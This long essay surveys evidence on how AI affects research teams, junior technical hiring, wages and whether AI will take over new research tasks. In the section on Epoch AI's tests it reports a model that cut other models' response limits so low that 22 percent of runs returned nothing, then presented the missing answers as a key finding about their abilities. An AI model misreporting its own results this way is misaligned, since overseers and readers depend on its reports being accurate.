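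Fourie describes a study by Jiang and Wang (2026), who found that AI narrowed the productivity gap between economists with and without research assistants. Those without assistants published a larger share of their work in top journals than before. For them, AI seems to do what an assistant would have done. No assistant loses a job as a result, but an economist who used to apply for money to hire one may stop applying. At the same time, economists who already had assistants may be giving them more to do.

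### No detectable change up to 2025

In the study that introduced his model of growing and shrinking teams, Fourie also looked for the first signs of growth, following 2,279 principal investigators month by month through 36,186 preprints. He scored how physical each person's research was using abstracts written before 2020, so AI could not have influenced the score. If AI was enlarging teams, the number of authors on preprints should have grown faster for investigators who work mainly on computers than for those at the bench.

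He found no such difference up to December 2025, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. He also found no difference in the number of papers or in the total number of authors each investigator worked with over a year. A provisional extension to June 2026 gave the same result. The margin of error is much larger than the estimate, so modest changes in either direction remain possible.

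Few researchers had yet given AI whole tasks. Anthropic's survey of social scientists dates the surge in coding agents to late December 2025. Fourie argues that agents could not plausibly have affected author counts before the second half of 2026, because teams form well before they post a preprint.

This limits the other studies as well. PLOS ONE papers from 2025 describe projects that mostly began in 2023 or 2024, when scientists were asking a chatbot for help with a paragraph or a piece of code. Zhang and colleagues' data end in May 2025. Only Fourie's acknowledgements extend to the autumn of 2026, and many of the papers from the last months of his data also began before agents were common. So these studies provide little evidence about what happens when AI does a whole analysis by itself, the possibility that worries people most.

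### Why the counts disagree

| Study | How it identifies AI use | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI method in the title or abstract | Authors per paper | 19% fewer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wording typical of AI | Authors per paper | 4% fewer |
| Bianchini and Coroama | Publication after 2022 | Share of authors doing each activity | Up to 2.7 points lower |
| Hosseinioun and colleagues | AI in the proposal | Planned team and staff budget | Larger |
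| Fourie, on assistants | Authors' own statements | Assistants thanked by name | 0.55 more |
| Fourie, on investigators | Growth in AI's abilities and the kind of research | Authors per preprint | No detectable change |

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of projects. The AI papers with fewer authors are often analyses of existing data, while the proposals with larger teams may add AI to an already large experimental programme. The AI projects differ from the others for reasons besides AI, so neither comparison shows how many people the same project would have needed without it.

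The studies also count different people, because authorship rules vary between fields. A programmer who writes the analysis may be listed as an author on a biology paper but only thanked in the acknowledgements of an economics paper. If economists replaced a co-author with a research assistant, the author list would get shorter and the acknowledgements longer. Fourie's data don't suggest that this is common, since papers that disclose AI use have no fewer authors than the rest. Even so, the differences in authorship rules are large enough that results from one field may not apply to another.

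Counts of authors do not show how many people a lab employs. Suppose a lab of nine people publishes four papers a year with seven authors each, which makes 28 places on author lists. With AI it publishes six papers with six authors each, or 36 places. Authors per paper have fallen by 14 percent and total places have risen by 29 percent. Both figures would be the same whether the lab still had nine people, had shrunk to eight who each appeared on more papers than before, or had grown to eleven.

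Grant budgets come closest to a record of team size because grants pay salaries, but a proposal lists the staff a team hopes to hire. A lab that wins the grant may later leave a post empty and spend the money on computing.

The studies rule out a collapse in the number of people per project before 2026. The differences in team size that are plausibly due to chatbots are a few percent at most. Funding differences alone could hide or create effects of that size, since average NIH awards differ by 13 percent between AI and other projects.

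### Records that would settle it

Payroll records linked to individual grants would be the most useful evidence, because they would show how many people each project employed, in which jobs and for how many months, including those who never appear on a paper. Universities already hold these records because they have to account for how they spend grant money. Researchers would also need data on advertised vacancies, since payroll records show only that a lab didn't replace a departing technician, and the reason might have been lack of money.

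Assistants' timesheets would measure both terms of Fourie's formula, the hours each analysis takes and the number of analyses. He suggests linking project logs to records of assistants' time and tasks, which would also show whether longer acknowledgements come from new hires or from the same assistants working on more papers.

Bianchini and Coroama propose that journals ask authors to rate how much AI contributed to each of the 14 roles, from none to almost everything. Researchers could then compare a team that used AI for its code with one that didn't, instead of comparing papers from before and after 2022. The ratings would still depend on authors being honest about using a tool that some of their colleagues disapprove of.

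Even with perfect records, labs that choose AI would differ in other ways from labs that don't. A funder could solve this by using a lottery to award AI access and money for computing among the labs that apply, then following every applicant's payroll. Postdocs often have contracts of two or three years, so a lab that needs fewer people may not shrink until those contracts end. A lottery held in early 2027 would give a first answer around 2030.

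## Who is being hired in software and other technical work

Nobody has yet linked payrolls to research projects, but economists have payroll records for millions of people in other technical jobs, including software developers and data analysts. Total employment in these records is still growing, but young people are getting fewer of the jobs where AI can do much of the work.

### The 19 percent gap

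Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. They follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and measure employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

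The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the current gap comes from the fall in employment, and the rest from growth that these occupations missed.

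Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Young workers also left exposed jobs less often than before, whereas layoffs would have increased departures.

Employment also seems to depend on how people in an occupation use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's usage logs to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. Working with Claude made no clear difference for them, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster where working with Claude was common. Young people also did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and formal courses, while experienced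 workers did better in occupations that rely on practice.

Base pay has hardly diverged. Pay for technical staff often includes bonuses and shares, however, and the records leave these out.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several other differences between exposed occupations and the rest. The table compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

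| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth since November 2022, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. In each of the least exposed occupations, at most 35 percent of workers are graduates, so the unadjusted comparison is largely between graduate and non-graduate jobs. The adjustment may remove too much, because AI is good at what universities teach, and an occupation may be exposed because it employs graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the ends of a range. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3.

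In occupations where more than 70 percent of workers are graduates, young people's employment declined overall, and exposure made less difference than in the main results. Most research jobs require a degree, so these smaller estimates may be the better guide to them.

The decline is also harder to interpret because part of it reversed a pandemic boom. The most exposed occupations had gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss returned the gap to its earlier level in late 2022, and the other 17 came afterward.

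Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers reached 13 points in the ADP payroll records but only 2 points in the national American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap is small enough to be chance. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They disagree on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people did 7 points worse in the ADP records and 25 points better in the survey. Changes to its weights explain about half of the survey's surprising result. Universities belong to this sector, so the 19 percent gap is a poor guide to academic research posts.

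Summarizing their findings in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

### The interest-rate dispute

Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, blame interest rates rather than AI in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed 238 million online job advertisements and found that those for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year, although ChatGPT didn't appear until the end of November.

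Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that employers could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Almost half of the fall that the Stanford economists reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, and OpenAI didn't sell a version with privacy guarantees for companies until that August. Higher interest rates would plausibly affect the same jobs, since about 38 percent of the workers most exposed to AI are in information, finance and professional services, compared with under 2 percent of the least exposed.

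A general hiring freeze can also look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 people to 300. The group aged 26 to 29 loses its oldest members but gains the people who were 25, so it stays at 400. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel, as they would in a general freeze.

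The Stanford economists replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper used estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, and found that occupations exposed to AI respond less than average. Construction, for example, is sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for interest rates therefore leaves the gap in the table unchanged. But the estimates predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

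The fall in exposed jobs relative to other jobs in the same firms became statistically significant only in 2024, so other factors probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. The gap between the two groups has widened since then, even though interest rates levelled off and then came down, which counts against interest rates as the whole explanation.

Other evidence also suggests a mixture of causes. In a Census Bureau study of government records, Tucker found a 12.4 percent fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Analyses from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis emphasize different causes. *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) attributes young people's difficulties to a labour market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly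 half of the rise in youth unemployment in the bank's district to AI-related changes in demand.

Young people are also struggling in work that AI barely affects. Employment rates of young adults at every level of education have grown more slowly than those of other workers, according to Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs*. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points for the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points for the least exposed. The simplest explanation that fits the evidence is that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the fall in junior hiring, and that AI has added to it since about 2024.

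### Denmark, France and Canada

Economists in Denmark have data on which workers and workplaces use AI, so they don't have to rely on exposure ratings. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links large surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had launched chatbot initiatives, and workers reported higher productivity and new AI-related tasks. But neither earnings nor hours had changed, for workers or workplaces. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent after two years, including in early-career jobs.

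Employment of young Danes in jobs exposed to AI has fallen too, but no faster in workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots than in others. This is good evidence that something other than AI caused the Danish decline. But the evidence covers only the first two years of chatbots, before companies began to use agents widely.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. That resembles the American payroll data. According to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure. *The Weakest Link*, from the Canadian research centre CSLS, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak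 hiring rather than layoffs. Hiring in Canada is weak for young people generally, so the same pattern in American data isn't enough to identify AI as the cause.

### What a finding of no effect can exclude

Many studies have found no effect of AI on total employment. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculate how large an effect those studies could have missed.

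Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent between 4.1 and 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for every hour of use. If employers cut an hour of employment for every hour saved, employment would fall by 0.36 for each unit of AI use. Meng and Chen re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, which had found no clear effect, and concluded that the data were consistent with a fall of up to 0.39. The data therefore couldn't rule out that employers had cut an hour of employment for every hour saved. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to exposure, which nobody has confirmed.

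The same figures limit how large the total effect can have been. If AI saves 2 percent of working hours and firms turn all of that into job cuts, about 2 percent of jobs disappear. If firms made the whole cut by not replacing workers in one age group that makes up a tenth of their staff, that group would shrink by a fifth, which is close to the gap in the American payroll data. This arithmetic is rough because savings vary a great deal between occupations, but it shows that total employment can hold steady while employment of young workers falls sharply.

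### Programmers and software developers

Software work is the closest match to research programming, and coding is one of the most common uses of AI. Crane and Soto (2026) point out in *AI and Coder Employment* that computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 percent of American workers but accounted for more than a third of conversations with Claude in early 2025.

Official statistics count computer programmers and software developers separately. In principle, a programmer writes and tests code to somebody else's design, while a developer also designs the software and meets clients. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 92,230 programmers and 1,687,890 developers in May 2025. The number of programmers was 16 percent lower than a year earlier, when there were 109,870 according to the web page *Computer Programmers salary*, which reproduces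 the Bureau's figures. Each year's figures pool three years of surveys, and those for 2025 include responses from as early as November 2022, so they lag behind the market.

The numbers of programmers and developers have long moved in opposite directions, so AI can't be the only reason that programming jobs are disappearing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also notes that some programmers become developers as they gain experience. If all 17,640 missing programmers had done so, they would have added only about 1 percent to the number of developers. The two jobs also overlap in practice. Crane and Soto found from workers' descriptions of their duties that developers write a lot of code, although the official task list suggests otherwise.

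Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, combined programmers, developers and other occupations that depend on coding. To separate a problem specific to coders from a slump in the industries that employ them, they calculated how many coders there would be if coders had stayed a constant share of each industry. If an industry shrank from 1,000 workers to 950, for example, its 100 coders should have become 95. If only 90 remained, five of the ten losses would be specific to coders.

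Employment of coders is still growing, but since ChatGPT's release its annual growth has been about 3 percentage points lower than before, after allowing for changes in the industries where coders work. Over three years, that would leave employment about 9 percent below its earlier path. About 40 percent of coders work for contractors that provide computing services to other companies, so their jobs depend partly on how much of this work their clients now do themselves with AI.

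TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, is more optimistic. It argues that demand for software is elastic enough that better tools have increased the number of developers. This describes the past well, and the slower growth since 2022 doesn't refute it, because companies need time to develop new products.

The official projections also show stronger growth in jobs that combine coding with other skills. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that from 2025 to 2035 the number of data scientists will grow by 34.6 percent, computer and information research scientists by 21.8 percent, and jobs in the life, physical and social sciences by 7.5 percent. The number of programmers will fall by 7.3 percent, according to Wagedex's *Software Developers*. But the Bureau assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are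 unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

### Firms that adopted a coding assistant

The best evidence of what AI itself does to hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 percent of American programmers. All of them already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, when it launched its Copilot coding assistant for businesses in January 2023. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

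Early adopters of AI were already hiring more people each month than other firms, so simply comparing the two groups can't show how AI affects hiring. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates of firms' regular contract reviews. These reviews already bring together the lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers a large company needs to buy new software. Firms had set the dates before Copilot existed, so the timing was unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

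Technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower in firms that had already had their review. The review led fewer than half of those firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect on those that did must be larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29 percent, or about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. Two checks support the result. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff.

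The decline was in junior hiring for jobs that consist mostly of coding. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical recruits started in jobs with a lot of coding, and the estimates imply that adoption cuts this to 52 percent. Firms didn't dismiss more people, and their technical headcount didn't change in the first year. The reduction in hiring was less than 0.2 percent of an average firm's workforce per quarter, which is too small to show up in a study of total employment.

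Employers also became choosier about experienced software engineers. Those they hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. This is encouraging for scientists with doctorates who want to move into software, but not for graduates hoping to start their careers there.

Raymond and Dillon's results partly support both sides of the interest-rate dispute. They estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Firms that never adopted Copilot also cut their monthly hiring rate from 2.7 to 1.8 percent between January 2022 and December 2024.

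The study's estimates cover only the first year after a review, and junior engineers whom large firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. The data end in June 2025. Until then Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, while current agents can complete whole tasks. Hiring could fall further as a result, or recover as firms start projects they couldn't afford before.

Hosseini and Lichtinger, in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), looked at a much wider range of employers. They used American résumés and job advertisements, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its business. Junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mostly because hiring slowed, while senior employment kept rising. These firms chose to adopt AI, so the comparison is weaker than one based on contract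 dates, but the results agree. However, Meng and Chen mention a study by Baird and colleagues that found a positive association between AI and entry-level hiring.

Employers are changing jobs as well as cutting them. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to judge which tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements AI could speed up substantially. The share of such tasks fell from the third quarter of 2023. About 52 percent of the fall came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and 39 percent from changes in the tasks listed for the same kinds of job. This supports the view that old tasks give way to new ones, though employers may also stop mentioning routine coding because they assume applicants will do it with AI.

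### Paying for training with routine work

In experiments, novices usually gain more speed from AI than experts do, yet firms that adopt it hire fewer novices. This may be partly because novices exchange work for training, an idea Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo develop in *Training in the Age of AI* (2025). Trainees rarely have the money to buy an expert's teaching, so they do routine work for less than it is worth instead. If AI does that work, they have nothing to offer in return for training.

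Suppose a firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year, and a senior colleague spends $20,000 worth of time teaching them. The trainee does routine work worth $80,000, so the firm breaks even. Then a tool starts doing the same work for $10,000. The trainee's work is now worth no more than that to the firm, so it loses $70,000 a year. To break even again, it would have to stop paying the trainee and charge them $10,000 a year.

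A firm could accept a loss on a trainee as an investment if the trainee later stayed for less than the market wage. But a trained worker can leave for a competitor that didn't pay for the training. Coding and statistics are useful at many firms, and the economist Gary Becker argued in the 1960s that firms won't pay for skills that workers can use elsewhere.

AI could also help trainees. If it answers their questions, seniors spend less time teaching. If it makes experts more productive and better paid, young people may accept lower pay, or borrow, to become experts. Trainees who use AI may also do more valuable work than the old routine tasks. Nobody has measured which effects are stronger. The fall in junior hiring fits Garicano and Rayo's argument, but it would also happen if firms needed less code and did not consider training at all.

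Fellowships protect some doctoral students from this, but a student on a research grant is in much the same position as the trainee in the example. Grants could include training money that the supervisor can't spend on software.

People can also learn less in the jobs they do get. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model people who make decisions using general knowledge that everybody shares and specific knowledge of their own situation. When people work to understand their own problems, they also add a little to the shared knowledge. For example, a postdoc who spends a week finding out why an instrument gives odd readings may publish a note that helps other labs. If AI tells her the answer, she saves the week but doesn't publish the note.

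Each person gains by asking the AI but ignores the resulting loss to shared knowledge. In the model, if AI advice is accurate enough and people cut back their own effort sharply enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice remains good. The argument is purely theoretical, and it is weaker if AI systems add to general knowledge themselves, as they already do in mathematics, or if labs record and publish what the AI finds.

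### Where senior researchers will come from

How much a fall in junior hiring reduces the later supply of senior researchers depends on what share of juniors normally reach senior posts. Suppose a field has 1,000 senior researchers who each serve 25 years, so it has to replace 40 a year. If one junior in four eventually gets a senior post, the field needs to hire 160 juniors a year. If junior hiring falls by 40 percent, as it did for junior software engineers at firms that adopted Copilot, the field hires 96 a year. It can still fill every senior vacancy if it promotes 42 percent of them instead of 25 percent.

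If four in five juniors become senior, as might happen in a company that trains its own staff, the field needs only 50 new juniors a year to fill 40 senior posts. The same cut leaves 30 new juniors, so even if all 30 become senior, ten senior posts a year stay empty.

Academic science trains many more people than it has permanent posts for, so it could lose a lot of junior posts without running out of candidates for senior ones, though it would have fewer to choose from and they might have had less practice. Research teams in companies are probably more vulnerable. A company can recruit experienced people from its competitors, but that won't prevent a shortage across the industry if nobody is training them.

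A doctorate and a postdoc together take about ten years, so cutting junior hiring in 2026 would leave fewer candidates for senior posts in the mid-2030s. Until then, there could still seem to be enough senior researchers. AI may be doing some of their current work by the mid-2030s, which would make a shortage less serious.

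## Whether AI will also do the new tasks

Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do the new work that appeared. A power loom could not repair itself or sell cloth, and the electronic computers that replaced the human computers at Langley could not write their own programs. AI is more general, so a lab that hires somebody to audit AI output may find two years later that a better AI system can do the auditing too.

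In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks restore the demand for labour because people are better at them than machines. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens without that advantage. He imagines an economy that has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.)

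### Work that growth depends on

In Restrepo's model, computing power, or "compute", can reproduce any kind of work, including physical work, since computers can control machines. Some kinds of work take much more compute than others, and the economy's supply is limited at any moment but keeps growing. Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the missing person even in work that seems to need a human touch, and asks whether anybody would keep sick children from a superhuman diagnostic system because it lacked "the human touch".

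AGI could do every job, but people would still do some of them because the computing power needed to replace them would be more useful elsewhere. To identify these jobs, Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He suggests that energy production, logistics and scientific progress are bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and literature are supplementary. He thinks the work of academic economists may also be supplementary.

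Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose science needs equal numbers of simulations and experiments, AI runs the simulations, and people run the experiments. If compute doubles every year, AI can run twice as many simulations each year, but the same people can run only as many experiments as before. Before long, more simulations are useless, and the extra compute does more good controlling laboratory robots. People can still run experiments alongside the robots, but progress no longer depends on human work.

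New tasks don't change this result. Machines will eventually audit AI systems if growth depends on that work, but otherwise people may keep doing it. In research, machines are certain to take on the work that growth depends on most, while people may keep the work it doesn't need. Fortune (2026) puts Restrepo's point more bluntly, saying that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

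Restrepo extends the model to science and, for simplicity, treats all scientific work as a bottleneck, so AI ends up doing some of every kind. Technological progress then depends on the growth of compute instead of the number of scientists. He also finds that an economy whose science lags behind what its resources allow should give science priority for compute during the transition. If governments and companies did this, scientists would face competition from machines earlier than hotel staff would.

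### What a scientist would earn

People still earn wages in this economy because their work saves compute. Suppose a data analyst can either clean data or design studies. Reproducing an hour of cleaning takes one unit of compute, reproducing an hour of study design takes 20, and a unit of compute could produce $3 of output elsewhere. The analyst saves $3 an hour by cleaning data and $60 an hour by designing studies, so she designs studies and earns $60. In general,

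wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to reproduce the person's hardest work

Her pay can't rise above $60 however rich the economy becomes, because at a higher wage an employer would use compute instead. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate their work too. Wages therefore stop growing with the economy, and their share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 10^28 for everybody alive. He also cites an estimate that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Even if the estimate for computers is a trillion times too high, human work would be a negligible part of the total.

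Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so they would not collectively accept less. This argument fails if the rest of the economy can outbid the zone for land or energy it needs. It also covers only total wages, so a scientist whose skill used to be scarce could still lose a lot.

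The model predicts low pay rather than unemployment, because wages adjust until everybody has work. Research salaries adjust much less. Suppose a university's scale sets a postdoc's salary at $65,000 and compute can do the same work for $40,000. In the model, the postdoc would take a pay cut and keep the job. A real university would probably leave the post empty unless somebody funded it for another reason, such as training.

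### Opposite assumptions about judgment

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe AI as a tool that helps scientists search huge numbers of possible combinations, such as candidate molecules, but does not replace them. They treat human judgment as indispensable for understanding context, weighing trade-offs and abductive inference (working out the most likely explanation of a surprising observation). For example, if a sensor's readings jump every Tuesday, a good scientist checks whether the cleaning schedule explains the jumps before announcing a new phenomenon.

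Judgment is expected to matter most where data are sparse. AI therefore offers more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where scientists rarely find an anomaly they can learn from. It also helps more with design, as AlphaFold does, than with coming up with questions.

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can reproduce any task, while Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that people remain necessary for some. Neither side derives its assumption. Part of the difference is about timing, since Restrepo describes the long run and the other three describe tools that scientists use now. Restrepo could therefore be right about 2050 even if the others are right about 2027. Evidence of how well AI does at research tasks that require judgment, and whether it is catching up, would help to decide between them.

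### Mathematics as an early test

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open problems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record on a combined index of mathematics tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 stayed slightly ahead on software.

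The scientist Wouter Mol explains in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (2026) that these two fields came first because a computer can check the answers to even their hardest questions, and AI companies train models by rewarding verifiably correct answers. He expects theoretical physics and computational biology to follow.

Easy checking also removes a new job researchers might have hoped for. Once a computer has checked a formal proof, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The new work left in mathematics is mostly choosing problems, explaining results and connecting them to other parts of the field.

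AI's success with open problems is weak evidence that it can choose them. Decades ago, mathematicians stated the famous conjectures exactly and agreed that they mattered. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still considers people better at identifying questions that are important rather than merely tractable. King has reason to judge machines favourably, since he led the project that built Adam, a robot that discovered new facts about yeast genes by forming hypotheses and testing them.

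Mol asks how a PhD student can compete with a swarm of AI agents, and why anybody would pay experts large salaries when a model can solve some problems for a few dollars. In Restrepo's terms, people could then earn at most a few dollars for solving those problems. Mol answers that people will still want to understand the results and decide which questions matter, so universities should concentrate on training people who can do both. Otherwise, he argues, hardly anyone could verify what a small elite with powerful computers tells them.

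This is a good argument that society should pay for mathematicians, but governments could accept it and still cut the grants. Mol himself fears that universities can't adapt fast enough. Mathematicians who teach have some protection because student numbers partly determine their posts, but postdocs on research grants don't.

Mathematics, at least in its purest branches, may also be supplementary in Restrepo's sense. People could then keep doing it, much as they still play chess, for whatever universities and patrons chose to pay.

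### AI on whole research tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 version of the test. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

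Epoch then marked the work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The score does not mean that AI can do 65 percent of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

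The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that required judgment. They could propose promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their responses so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

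This was a failure of abductive inference, which Agrawal, McHale and Oettl think needs people. The missing answers had two possible explanations, and a careful researcher would have checked the more ordinary one first. Human researchers make this mistake too, but a supervisor can explain it to them once and expect them to remember.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six models reached the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model closed about half of the remaining gap in one release. The last requirements are probably the hardest, so the next release may not close the rest.

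In the research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes them poor candidates for new tasks that involve judging research. They might still be useful for catching errors in code or arithmetic.

Two Claude models matched the standard of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Organisations that buy in routine analysis may therefore replace contractors before their own staff. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So there are already fewer tasks that only people can do, even at Epoch, where AI failed all the remaining tests.

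Epoch's test is small, and its staff set the standard for their own jobs. The models also get only one attempt, without help, which makes them look less useful than they would be with a colleague to answer questions. But this design suits a test of whether AI can replace a researcher, because an employer would still need a person if the AI needed constant help.

People who judge the same models by what they can do with a person present are more impressed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and that its gaps are now hard to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He adds that most jobs also involve the physical world and other people. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra, the same model that misread its own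 missing answers, the automated AI research intern he had wanted.

Interns are also valuable because they learn on the job. Epoch AI tested whether AI models improve with practice by having them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. The July 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they did. The result comes from one game and from models older than GPT-6 Astra, but it matters for new tasks because nobody has collected training data for them. Whoever can learn a new task from a few attempts has the advantage, and for now that seems to be people. This may not last long, since AI companies can collect examples of the task and train the next model on them.

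King thinks machines can already do the separate parts of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them into one system. His field aims to build an AI that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and he says progress is ahead of schedule. But he also thinks people are still ahead in hands-on experimental knowledge, social intelligence and moral responsibility. Of these, moral responsibility may protect posts for longest, because a hospital or drug regulator may insist that a named person answers for a trial however good the machine is. But one person can answer for many trials, so this would not protect many posts.

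### Hiring at the companies that build AI

AI companies have grown very quickly, even though they might be expected to need fewer researchers before anyone else does, since they have the best models and their own staff use them the most. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. By June 2026 Anthropic had roughly 5,000, according to Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026), a secondary account of the company's plans to go public.

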